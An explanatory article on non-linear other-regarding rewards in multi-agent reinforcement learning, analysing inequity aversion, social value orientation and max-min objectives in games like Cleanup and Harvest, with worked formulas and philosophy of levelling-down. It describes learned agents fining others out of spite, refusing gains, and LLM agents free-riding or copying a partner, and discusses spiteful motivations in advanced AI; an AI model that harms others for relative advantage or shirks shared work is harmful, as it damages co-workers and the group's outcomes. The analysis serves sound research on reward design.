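# How Non-Linear Other-Regarding Rewards Fail in Groups of AI Agents

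## How an agent's reward can depend on what others receive

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment, so the value of an action to one agent depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn.

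In the simplest case, each agent's reward is its own payoff, meaning what the environment gives it, such as points in a game. An other-regarding reward also depends on what other agents receive. This reward can be linear, with a fixed weight on everyone else's payoff, or non-linear, with a weight that depends on who is ahead and by how much. Economists devised some of the non-linear formulas to describe people, who often turn down money rather than accept a lopsided split. Machine-learning researchers later used these formulas as training rewards.

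### Social dilemmas

Designers mostly use other-regarding rewards because of social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, add the condition that the group's total payoff rises whenever one agent switches to cooperating. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook example, two cooperators might get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3.

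An agent has two reasons to defect here, which *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) calls greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator (4 beats 3), and fear is the worry about being exploited (1 beats 0). Some dilemmas have only one of the two.

In games with more players and hundreds of steps, "cooperate" and "defect" are no longer single moves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore define them as two sets of policies, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. They then compare average payoffs as the number of cooperators grows. For a game to count as a social dilemma, universal cooperation must pay more than both universal defection and cooperating while others defect. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when cooperators are few (fear),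 when they are many (greed), or in both cases.

### Cleanup and Harvest

The standard tests are two grid-based video games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents move around a map, each seeing only a 15-by-15 window of it, and each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

Cleanup is a public-goods problem. Apples grow in a field, but their growth slows as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and stops once waste covers 40 per cent of the water. Each episode begins just past that point, so no agent earns any reward until one leaves the field to clear waste, which earns no reward. Once a few agents are cleaning, any other agent does better by staying among the apples.

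Harvest is a commons problem in which an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents cooperate in Harvest by holding back from picking apples, whereas Cleanup requires them to act.

In both games an agent can also fire a fining beam at another agent. A hit lowers the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and there is no penalty for a miss. No agent receives the lost reward, so each fine lowers the group's total by 51 and can only benefit the group by changing how agents behave afterwards.

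Cleanup and Harvest give agents different reasons to defect. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in their own versions of both games, which are part of *SocialJax*, a suite of nine fast-running social dilemmas. In Cleanup, the reason was greed. Apples need at least three cleaners to grow, but once enough agents are cleaning, an agent earns more by picking apples. In the open-map version of Harvest, the reason was fear. An agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, but a single defector that takes the last apples in each patch greatly reduces everyone's returns.

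### Why selfish rewards and fully shared rewards both fall short

Agents that learn from their own payoff alone do poorly in these games. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of selfish agents. The agents fined one another heavily at first, learned to stop, and then failed to keep the river clean or to preserve the apple patches reliably. Willis and colleagues found that groups of two to four selfish learners kept the apples growing in their version of Harvest, while groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. Whoever picks an apple gets all of it, and in a larger group the picker bears a smaller share of the lost regrowth.

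Language models show similar behaviour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from several families, each trained on its own reward, converged on greedy play in every dilemma tested. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed eight recent models without extra training in variants of Cleanup and Harvest whose rules the models had to discover. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both, but no model fully resolved either dilemma.

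If every agent receives the same reward, the group's total payoff, then no agent gains by defecting at the group's expense. This obvious fix makes learning harder, however. Each agent's reward now depends on everybody's actions, so the agent can't easily tell whether its own action helped (the credit assignment problem). An agent can also collect the full reward while others do the work (the lazy-agent problem). Hughes and colleagues note that the difficulty grows with the number of agents.

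*SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, reports that the average return in Cleanup was 0 when agents learned from their own payoff, 970 under a common reward, and 1,780 when each agent gave a co-player's payoff half the weight of its own. Returns at that best setting varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 340. Cleanup is also not typical of the suite. In open Harvest and in a game about giving tokens to others, the fully common reward scored highest.

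Language-model agents can also become idle, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under a shared reward among the recurring failures. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents, one that plans and one that carries out the reasoning, both trained on whether the final answer is right. With training, the second agent influenced the discussion less, often just summarising or copying the first, and the pair's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This was partly due to the shared reward and partly because the training objective divided by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges. Removing that division helped but did not fully solve the problem.

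A shared reward does not always produce idle agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. Average scores over 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. In both studies the agents shared a single set of model weights, so weight sharing does not explain the difference. The time limit that Zarov and colleagues imposed may have contributed to it by making parallel work advantageous.

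### The four formulas

Between the selfish and the shared reward lies the linear mix, a fixed blend of an agent's own payoff and everyone else's. Write xᵢ for the payoff of agent i, Uᵢ for its reward and N for the number of agents. In the form that Willis and colleagues use,

Uᵢ = s · xᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) · Σ xⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents and s is the share of its own payoff that each agent keeps. Setting s to 1 gives a selfish agent, and setting it to 1/N gives the shared team reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, any s below three quarters removes the dilemma. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 4s; against a defector, cooperating yields 4(1 − s) and defecting yields 1.

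In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) use a two-player version and mostly keep the weight on the partner's payoff at or below one half. An agent with such a weight will sacrifice some of its own payoff only when doing so raises the pair's total. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) also adds a multiple of the other player's payoff in a model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and requires the multiple to be zero or more, which excludes spite.

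A linear mix takes no account of how payoffs are spread. With equal weights, 10 for one agent and 0 for the other counts the same as 5 each. Inequity aversion does take account of it, by subtracting a penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more. The formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain how people behave in economic experiments:

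Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up the gaps to everyone who is ahead of agent i, and the second adds up the gaps to everyone behind. The envy coefficient α scales the penalty for the first sum, and the guilt coefficient β scales the penalty for the second. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the penalties comparable across group sizes. Inequality between two other agents does not affect agent i's reward. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and never exceeds α because, they argue, people mind being behind more than being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) built the formula into agents that learned to bargain. Hughes and colleagues used it in Cleanup and Harvest, where they got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

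Social value orientation (SVO) is an idea from social psychology. It describes a preference for a particular ratio between others' average payoff and one's own. McKee and colleagues express the ratio as an angle. If m is the average payoff of the other agents and τ the target angle, then

θ = arctan(m / xᵢ)  and  Uᵢ = xᵢ − w · |τ − θ|

with w setting the strength of the preference. A target of 45° calls for equality between the agent and the average of the rest, 90° for everything to go to the others, and 0° for everything to go to the agent itself.

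The max-min objective equals the payoff of the worst-off agent:

Uᵢ = min(x₁, x₂, …)

de Jong and colleagues list maximising this quantity under the name egalitarian social welfare. All agents here receive the same reward, so the credit assignment problem of the team reward carries over. Intermediate functions exist too, such as the one in Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, where one exponent moves the reward from a weighted sum towards full equality.

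### Payoffs that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt wrote for situations in which everyone receives a single payoff and then compares. In Harvest one agent may eat an apple at step 40 and another at step 43. A comparison made step by step would register inequality first in one direction and then in the other, although the two agents are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues solved this with a running total for each agent, a decaying sum of its recent payoffs:

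eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + xⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts relative to earlier reward in the learning algorithm, and λ is another decay setting that the designer chooses. At each step, an inequity-averse agent receives its payoff for that step minus the envy and guilt penalties computed from the running totals. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to an agent's running total when the agent eats it, and about 0.35 of that remains ten steps later. McKee and colleagues smooth payoffs in the same way before computing the SVO angle.

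The running total also makes the coefficients stronger than they look, because an apple stays in the comparison for many steps. With γλ at 0.9, the envy penalty from one apple adds up, before discounting, to ten times the penalty on the first step, provided the eater stays ahead throughout. Agents need to see everyone's running total to make this comparison. Hughes and colleagues gave them that information, which Demir and colleagues regard as unrealistic for many applications.

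### The effective weight

The four formulas can be compared by their effective weights. The effective weight of agent i on agent j is the amount by which i's reward changes when j's payoff rises by one unit and all other payoffs stay the same. The weight is positive if i gains when j gains, and negative if i gains when j loses. It is state-dependent if it changes with the agents' payoffs, behaviour or history.

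| Reward | Effective weight on another agent j | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mix | (1 − s)/(N − 1) | Nothing |
| Inequity aversion | −α/(N − 1) if j is ahead; +β/(N − 1) if j is behind | j overtaking i or falling behind |
| SVO | +k while the angle is below the target, −k above it, where k = w/(N − 1) · xᵢ/(xᵢ² + m²) | Any change in payoffs; the sign flips at the target |
| Max-min | 1 if j alone is worst-off, otherwise 0 | Another agent becoming worst-off |

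The SVO entry is a slope, so it is exact only for small changes. It assumes angles in radians and payoffs above zero. Because the formula uses the average of the others' payoffs, it puts the same weight on each of them, rich or poor. With a target of 90°, that weight is never negative. With a target of 0°, which McKee and colleagues call individualistic, the weight is always negative, so an agent that follows the formula loses reward whenever others gain, rather than being indifferent to them.

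In this example, agents A, B and C receive payoffs of 4, 10 and 2, respectively. We examine A's reward with s = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.5, an SVO target of 45° and w = 10.

- Linear mix: 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × (10 + 2) = 5.
- Inequity aversion: A trails B by 6 and leads C by 2, so the reward is 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.
- SVO: the others average 6, which gives an angle of 56.3°. That is 11.3°, or 0.197 radians, past the target, and the reward is 4 − 1.97 = 2.03.
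- Max-min: C has the least, so the reward is 2.

| Reward | A's reward | Change if B gains 1 | Change if C gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mix | 5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| SVO | 2.03 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Max-min | 2 | 0 | +1 |

Under SVO, A loses reward even when C, the poorest of the three, gains, because C's gain raises the other two agents' average payoff further above A's.

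If B's payoff drops from 10 to 3 and nothing else changes, A's inequity-averse weight on B goes from −0.5 to +0.25, and its SVO weight on B goes from −0.36 to about +0.85. The linear weight stays at +0.25 and the max-min weight stays at 0. A's linear reward falls from 5 to 3.25, but its inequity-averse reward rises from 0.5 to 3.25, even though A's own payoff is still 4 and no one is better off.

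### Four failures

Effective weights that vary in this way can cause four problems in a group of learning agents. An agent with a negative weight on another can increase its reward by sacrificing some of its own payoff to reduce the other's, either out of spite, with no later material gain, or as costly punishment. Levelling-down occurs when a reward favours a more equal outcome that the group reaches by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. A selfish co-player can exploit an agent that places a positive weight on it by leaving that agent to do the unrewarded work. A co-player can also manipulate a state-dependent weight, for example by keeping its own payoff low so that others go on working for its benefit.

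## When inequity aversion rewards harming others or refusing gains

An inequity-averse agent puts a negative weight on the payoff of every agent ahead of it, so its reward rises whenever one of them loses something. If the agent must give up some of its own payoff to cause such a loss, whether its reward still rises depends on how much it gives up.

### The spite threshold

Suppose that agent i is behind agent j and can give up c of its own payoff to destroy k of j's. Agent i's payoff falls by c. The gap between them shrinks by k − c, because j drops by k while i drops by c, and this lowers i's envy penalty by α(k − c). The net change in i's reward is −c + α(k − c), which is positive when

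α > c/(k − c)

This spite threshold assumes that the two agents compare payoffs once, that j does not respond, that i does not end up ahead of j, and that k is larger than c. If i loses as much as j, the gap stays the same and no envy coefficient is large enough to make the harm worthwhile to i.

Fehr and Schmidt state the same condition as an exchange rate. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if this costs the other player more than (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars when α is 1 and 1.25 dollars when α is 4. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 50 reward from the agent it hits and 1 from the agent that fires it, so between two agents the threshold for α is 1/49, or about 0.02.

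That figure holds only if j leads by at least 49. If j's lead g is smaller, the fine puts i ahead, so i's envy penalty falls by only αg and i incurs a guilt penalty. The change in i's reward is then −c + αg − β(k − c − g). With α at 5 and β at 0, the fine still raises i's reward if g is more than 0.2.

The same rule applies to rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of 1, and the other either accepts a share s or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. By rejecting, the responder loses s and the proposer loses 1 − s. The responder rejects when α > s/(1 − 2s), so a responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below one third.

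The incentive to harm others or refuse gains weakens in larger groups, because the formula divides each gap by N − 1 while the reward an agent gives up by acting stays the same. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market in which several responders compete for one offer. With four responders, one with α = 1 and β = 0 rejects only offers below one sixth of the surplus, even if all the others reject, and this threshold falls towards zero as the number of responders grows. If any other responder accepts, rejecting the offer no longer prevents the unequal outcome, so even a very inequity-averse responder does better by accepting too.

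### A fixed fine in a group of five

The fining beam is cheap enough to overcome this dilution. Take five agents with α at 5 and β at 0, and suppose that agent A is behind all four others, with B leading it by four apples. Each unit of each gap costs A 5/4 = 1.25. If A fines B, A's reward changes as follows:

- A's own payoff falls by 1.
- The gaps to the other three agents each widen by 1, which costs 3 × 1.25 = 3.75.
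- B's lead of 4 disappears, which saves 4 × 1.25 = 5.

A's reward rises by 0.25, while the group's total payoff falls by 51. Destroying 5 of B's payoff would have raised A's reward as much as destroying 50, since A gains nothing from pushing B's payoff below its own.

The fine breaks even for A when B leads by 3.8 apples. Most of that threshold is due to the three bystanders, who move further ahead of A when A pays for the fine. If A were at least one apple ahead of them, a one-apple lead by B would be enough. A small guilt coefficient raises the threshold only slightly, to about 4.2 at the β of 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues used for their strongest results, so A needs to trail B by five apples instead of four.

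### When destruction raises the sum of rewards

The fine in this example benefits A at everyone else's expense. The formula can also make destruction look good for the group if we measure the group's success by summing all agents' rewards, including the penalties.

Suppose that all N agents have the same α and β, and the top earner loses one unit while staying on top. Its payoff falls by 1, but its lead over each of the others also shrinks by 1, which saves it β in guilt. Each of the other N − 1 agents saves α/(N − 1) in envy, or α between them. The sum of rewards changes by

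−1 + β + α

and therefore rises whenever α + β exceeds 1. No one has received the lost unit.

With α at 5 and β at 0.05, destroying one unit of the highest payoff raises the sum by 4.05. In a group of five, destroying one unit of the second-highest payoff also raises it, by about 1.5. Fehr and Schmidt's limits on the coefficients allow this. To estimate how often a random group contains players who would enforce cooperation, they count inequity-averse players with α at 1 or 4 and β at 0.6, so the coefficients add up to 1.6 or 4.6.

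Agents that learn independently do not maximise this sum, and the top earner's own reward still falls when β is below 1. The condition matters when a designer trains agents on the sum of these rewards or uses it to select among trained groups, because a group could then score better while its payoffs fall.

### Refusing to earn

An agent that is ahead of everyone can also raise its reward by lowering its own payoff. Giving up one unit reduces its payoff by 1 and its penalty for being ahead by β, so its reward rises when β exceeds 1. Fehr and Schmidt exclude this by assumption. A player with β at 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce its lead, which they consider very implausible. With β at 0.5, a player in a two-person game is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player.

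The lower limit of 0 on β excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but argue that they hardly affect the outcome in the games studied. A free-rider with a negative β would pay to punish cooperators only if β were strongly negative. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that it would have to be −3 or lower in a group of four where removing one unit from someone costs half a unit.

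Designers of learning agents don't have to follow Fehr and Schmidt's rule that β never exceeds α. Demir and colleagues chose coefficients by grid search and used a β of 0.1 with an α of 0.05 in Coins, a two-player game in which players lose points when the other player takes their coins. More importantly, a β far below 1 can make an agent refuse gains when the comparison uses running totals.

Suppose that an agent is ahead of everyone and can eat an apple worth 1. After k steps, (γλ)ᵏ of the apple remains in its running total and costs it a guilt penalty of β(γλ)ᵏ. The learning algorithm discounts a penalty k steps away by γᵏ, so the total cost of eating the apple is

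β · (1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + …) = β/(1 − γ²λ)

The apple itself counts only once. The agent therefore does better by refusing it when

β > 1 − γ²λ

| How agents compare payoffs | Refusal when β exceeds |
|---|---|
| Once, with no running total | 1 |
| Running total, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.9 | 0.118 |
| Running total, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.975 | 0.044 |

A β of 0.05 is well below the bound in the second row but above the bound in the third, so the decay setting λ can determine whether an agent that is ahead keeps earning. Demir and colleagues used the second row's values, and their β stayed below 0.118 in both Coins and Harvest.

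The calculation assumes that the agent stays ahead of everyone for as long as the apple counts, that refusing the apple changes nobody else's payoff, and that many steps remain. With 20 steps left, the bound in the last row rises from 0.044 to about 0.074, and at the final step it is 1. If others are about to catch up, the penalty stops early and eating becomes more attractive. If another agent is ahead, eating also reduces the envy penalty.

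Comparing running totals lowers the spite threshold by the same factor. An agent that closes a gap by harming another avoids the envy penalty at every step until the gap would have faded. For an agent that stays behind throughout, the condition for spite therefore becomes α > (1 − γ²λ) · c/(k − c). With λ at 0.9, the threshold is about an eighth of its single-comparison value. In the group of five, the lead at which A breaks even falls from 3.8 to about 3.1.

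The refusal condition matches an observation in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), where agents stopped eating in Cleanup under a strong penalty for being ahead. The condition doesn't explain why the low earners in one of Demir and colleagues' experiments stopped moving, because an agent that is behind gains more than 1 in reward from every apple. The low earners may have failed to learn from a reward that was mostly penalty.

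Mohamed and colleagues also tested a design in which the penalties do not accumulate. It leaves the reward unchanged and uses the comparison between agents only to weight each agent's results in policy updates. An agent that is ahead of everyone gives its own results a weight of 1 − β, which is positive for any β below 1, so it no longer has an incentive to refuse gains. An agent still gives a negative weight of −α/(N − 1) to the results of any agent ahead of it, so the incentive to harm those agents remains. This version was less effective than the one that changes the reward.

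### The same incentives under social value orientation

Under SVO, an agent whose co-players earn too much relative to its target can move back towards the target by lowering what they have.

In the earlier example, A, B and C had payoffs of 4, 10 and 2, and A's reward was 2.03 with a target of 45° and w at 10. If A pays 1 to destroy 6 of B's payoff, A has 3 and the others average 3. The penalty disappears and A's reward rises to 3, while the sum of the three payoffs falls from 16 to 9. For small changes, paying c to destroy k raises the reward of an agent above its target angle when

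w · (xᵢ · k/(N − 1) − m · c) > c · (xᵢ² + m²)

where m is again the average payoff of the others.

A would gain just as much by destroying 6 units of C's payoff, but under inequity aversion it matters whether B or C loses them. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, A's inequity-averse reward rises from 0.5 to 2.25 if B loses the 6 units and falls to −2.25 if C does. Fehr and Schmidt objected that a rival model by the economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels lacks this distinction. In that model, people compare themselves with the group average, so they would be indifferent between punishing a free-rider and punishing a contributor. The model therefore can't explain why people punish free-riders rather than contributors.

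An agent that is ahead of its target share may also raise its reward by giving something up. If it has 4 and the others average 3, its reward is 2.58, again with w at 10. Throwing away one unit raises that to 3. Giving up a small amount increases the reward when w exceeds (xᵢ² + m²)/m, so the incentive is strongest when payoffs are low.

As McKee and colleagues note, the angle does not depend on the size of the payoffs. A group in which everyone earns 1 and a group in which everyone earns 100 both have an angle of 45°, so an agent's only reason to prefer the second is its own payoff. When nobody earns anything, all running totals shrink in the same proportion. The gaps in an inequity-averse reward shrink with them, but the angle, and therefore its penalty, does not change until someone receives a new payoff.

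Higher target angles make it less likely that an agent gains by harming others. At 45°, the weight on the others turns negative once the others on average earn more than the agent, while at 75° they must earn more than 3.7 times as much.

Heavy fines can make payoffs negative, which makes the SVO angle hard to interpret. Demir and colleagues point out that the angle is negative both when an agent gains while others lose and when it loses while others gain, although the first agent is selfish and the second highly altruistic. They avoid this by rescaling each agent's running total using its own lowest and highest values so far. Rescaling also reduces the incentive to attack agents that earn more only because their apples are worth more. In their Harvest experiment, low earners with ordinary SVO rewards aimed their beams at such agents.

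### How mutual fining can become a cycle

Each fine changes who is behind, and therefore who gains from the next one. Suppose A has 10 and B has 14, α is 5 and β is 0 for both, and each agent considers only the immediate effect of a fine.

| Event | A's payoff | B's payoff | Agent behind | Change in reward for the agent that fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 14 | A, by 4 | |
| A fines B | 9 | −36 | B, by 45 | +19 |
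| B fines A | −41 | −37 | A, by 4 | +224 |
| A fines B | −42 | −87 | B, by 45 | +19 |

Every fine raises the reward of the agent that imposes it. Each pair of fines lowers both agents' payoffs and rewards by 51 and returns the gap to 4, so A has the same incentive as at the start.

The outcome is no better if both agents choose simultaneously. Whatever B does, A gets a higher reward by fining, and B, knowing this, does better by fining too. The envy term leaves both agents 51 below where they would have been without any fines, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

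In a larger group, one fine can give the fined agent a reason to fine several others. An agent that has just lost 50 is usually far behind everyone else, and by the calculation above it gains from fining anyone who leads it by more than 3.8. Inequity aversion depends only on payoffs, so the agent may gain most from fining a wealthy bystander rather than the agent that fined it.

In mutual fining, the agents keep making the same choice while their payoffs fall and they take turns at being behind. This differs from better-known cycles in game theory, such as those in matching pennies, which *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) describes. In that game, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The loser would always rather have turned their coin over, so players who keep adjusting can cycle without settling, but the possible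 payoffs never change.

Powers and colleagues call a negative weight on another player's payoff "partial spite". With a fixed weight, that spite remains whatever happens to the payoffs. Under inequity aversion it disappears once the other agent is no longer ahead, so several things can stop the fining:

- **Cost.** If a fine costs more or destroys less, the spite threshold rises. A beam that cost 10 and destroyed 12 would need an α above 5 between two agents.
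- **An expected reply.** An agent that has learned to expect a fine in return compares its reward now with its reward after both fines, which in the example is 51 lower. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents that fine others avoid hitting one another for this reason.
- **Equal payoffs.** When nobody is behind, a fine only costs the agent that fires it.
- **Guilt.** A fine that overshoots leaves the agent ahead. In the two-agent example, a β above 0.42 makes A's first fine unprofitable.
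- **Time.** Running totals fade. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, a gap of 45 shrinks to about 4.5 in twenty steps if nothing else happens.

The fixed size of the fine also matters. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of punishment, players choose how much to take away, and punishers take just enough to make the offender's payoff equal to their own, which leaves the offender no reason to retaliate. A beam that always removes 50 puts the offender behind the punisher whenever the offender's lead was smaller than 49.

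### When the threat of punishment helps

The same negative weight can support cooperation by making threats to punish credible. Once someone has defected, a selfish agent has no reason to give up reward to punish them, so others can ignore its threats, whereas an agent that gains reward by punishing will carry out its threats.

Fehr and Schmidt show this in a two-stage game. In the first stage, n players decide how much of an endowment to contribute to a common pool, and each unit contributed pays every player a units, where a is between 1/n and 1. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff but raises the group's total. In the second stage, players see all contributions and can reduce one another's payoffs at a cost of c per unit.

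They prove that everyone contributing is an equilibrium if the group contains enough "conditionally cooperative enforcers", even if all the other players are selfish. An enforcer needs enough guilt to contribute when the others do (a + β of at least 1) and enough envy to punish a player who does not. If n′ is the number of enforcers, the envy condition is

c < α/[(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)]

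Suppose four players share a public good that returns 0.4 to each player for every unit contributed (a = 0.4), and a punisher gives up 0.2 to reduce another player's payoff by 1 (c = 0.2). One enforcer is then enough to sustain full contributions if its aversion to being behind, α, is above 1.5 and its aversion to being ahead, β, is at least 0.6.

For example, suppose that each of the four players has 10 units, and the single enforcer has an α of 4 and a β of 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 16. If a selfish player contributes nothing, that player gets 22 and the others get 12 each. The enforcer then removes 12.5 from the defector at a cost of 2.5, which leaves the enforcer and the defector with 9.5 each. Punishing raises the enforcer's reward from −1.3 to 2.8, so the selfish player should expect to be punished for defecting. Since 9.5 is less than 16, the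 selfish player contributes, and nobody is punished.

Without the punishment stage, envy discourages cooperation. Contributors earn less than free-riders, and the higher their envy coefficient α, the fewer free-riders they can tolerate before they stop contributing too. A high α is therefore useful only where agents can punish free-riders and the threat usually deters them.

The proof is a limited guide to training. It shows that full cooperation is an equilibrium, but the game has others, including one in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full cooperation because it is efficient and treats everyone equally, but they say their model does not explain how play changes over time. Learning agents start without knowing how others will respond. They usually have to defect and be fined before the threat affects their behaviour, so a group loses some reward to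 punishment even if it later needs none.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss the same trade-off for advanced AI systems in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They define spite more broadly, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences under at least some conditions. Such a motivation could arise in training because it commits an agent to fighting even at a loss, and others give way to an agent they expect to do that. It also makes destructive conflict more likely, since a spiteful agent minds the damage less when its opponent suffers too. They want AI systems to remain able to punish uncooperative behaviour. They acknowledge that competitors might offer worse deals to a system that seems less spiteful, but expect this effect to be small, partly because competitors may not know the system's preferences.

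A threat that always works also creates a problem for training. If agents learn to cooperate because any defection would bring unlimited retaliation, none of them defects and the retaliation never happens. Macé and colleagues point out that training then has no chance to make the punishment milder. The agents may look peaceful until one defects by mistake or meets a newcomer that has not learned to expect the threat.

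## Max-min objectives and the levelling-down objection

Under a max-min objective, an agent's effective weight on another is never negative, so making a richer agent poorer does not in itself raise anyone's reward. Often it doesn't lower anyone's reward either, and a group trained this way can waste much of what it could have earned. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a loss to the better-off can be an improvement when nobody gains from it, and their positions correspond closely to different training objectives.

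### The objection and the replies

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture. It is an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing inequality must be good in at least one respect, however it happens. Suppose a natural disaster destroys everything the better-off have beyond what others have. The view implies that this is an improvement in one respect, although some people are worse off and nobody is better off. In Parfit's starkest example, the view implies the same about blinding everyone who can see, even if this did nothing for those who are already blind.

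Parfit distinguishes strong egalitarians, who think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it harms no one, from moderate egalitarians, who think the benefits to the better-off always outweigh the inequality in such cases. Moderates would never choose to level down, but they must accept that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. Parfit (2012) rejects the reply that only the overall verdict matters, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

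Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the implication and attacks the principle that makes it seem absurd. This principle, which he calls the Slogan, says that an outcome can be worse in some way only if it is in some way worse for somebody. As a counterexample, he compares a world where saints do well and sinners do badly with one where the saints do just as well and the sinners do even better than the saints. The second world is worse for nobody, but many people would consider it less just, and if they can be right, the Slogan is false. Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan, arguing that freedom, rights and virtue matter because of how they affect people, but that the value of equality of outcome cannot be explained this way.

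Temkin does not recommend blinding anyone, because he is a pluralist: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He argues that pursuing justice, utility or freedom alone would also have terrible implications. He also mentions a more limited position, that equality has value in some circumstances but not in a world where everyone is blind.

A designer can follow the pluralists by subtracting a penalty for inequality that is too small to justify a loss that benefits no one. The sum of inequity-averse rewards meets this condition as long as α + β does not exceed 1. Above 1, the sum can favour such a loss, as Parfit's strong egalitarian would.

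*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) considers another defence of levelling down, that it may bring indirect benefits later. Among learning agents, punishment that deters free-riding is an example. But if the punishment works, later payoffs rise, so an objective based on payoffs over the whole episode already counts the benefit and doesn't need to reward the destruction of payoffs as well.

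### Reasons to favour the worst-off

Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how others are doing. Parfit compares this to the way people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. On the priority view, there is nothing good about a loss to the better-off that helps nobody.

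The max-min objective draws more on John Rawls, whose difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents, and that people choosing principles for a society without knowing their own place in it would protect the worst position. His principle covers a society's basic institutions, applies to a representative member of the worst-off group, and operates alongside principles of equal liberty and opportunity. A max-min reward goes well beyond what Rawls proposed because it gives absolute priority to whichever individual agent has the least.

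Favouring the worst-off can also be sensible in practice. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a delivery company whose system maximises completed deliveries and therefore neglects customers who are hard to reach. Sometimes fairness doesn't reduce the total reward. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses a repeated game in which the leader of each round gets 2 and the follower gets 1. Over two rounds, a fixed leader gets 4 and the follower gets 2, whereas taking turns gives each of them 3. The total is 6 either way, so only an objective that depends on the distribution can favour taking turns.

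Rawls was less clear about gains to the better-off that leave the worst-off unaffected. Parfit found three answers in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*: such gains make things worse, make no difference, or make things better. He thought the third was Rawls's real view. Temkin also notes the inconsistency. Training objectives differ in the same way, since some penalize such gains, some ignore them, and some reward them.

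### Three classes of objective

An objective rewards levelling-down if its effective weight on the better-off agents is negative, penalises it if that weight is always positive, and does neither if the weight is zero.

Suppose agents A, B and C again have payoffs of 4, 10 and 2, and B loses 6 units that nobody else receives. The table shows how each objective scores the group before and after the loss.

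| Objective | Payoffs 4, 10, 2 | Payoffs 4, 4, 2 | Effect of B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of inequity-averse rewards (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 4 | 7 | Rises |
| Minus the Gini coefficient | −0.33 | −0.13 | Rises |
| Minus the coefficient of variation | −0.64 | −0.28 | Rises |
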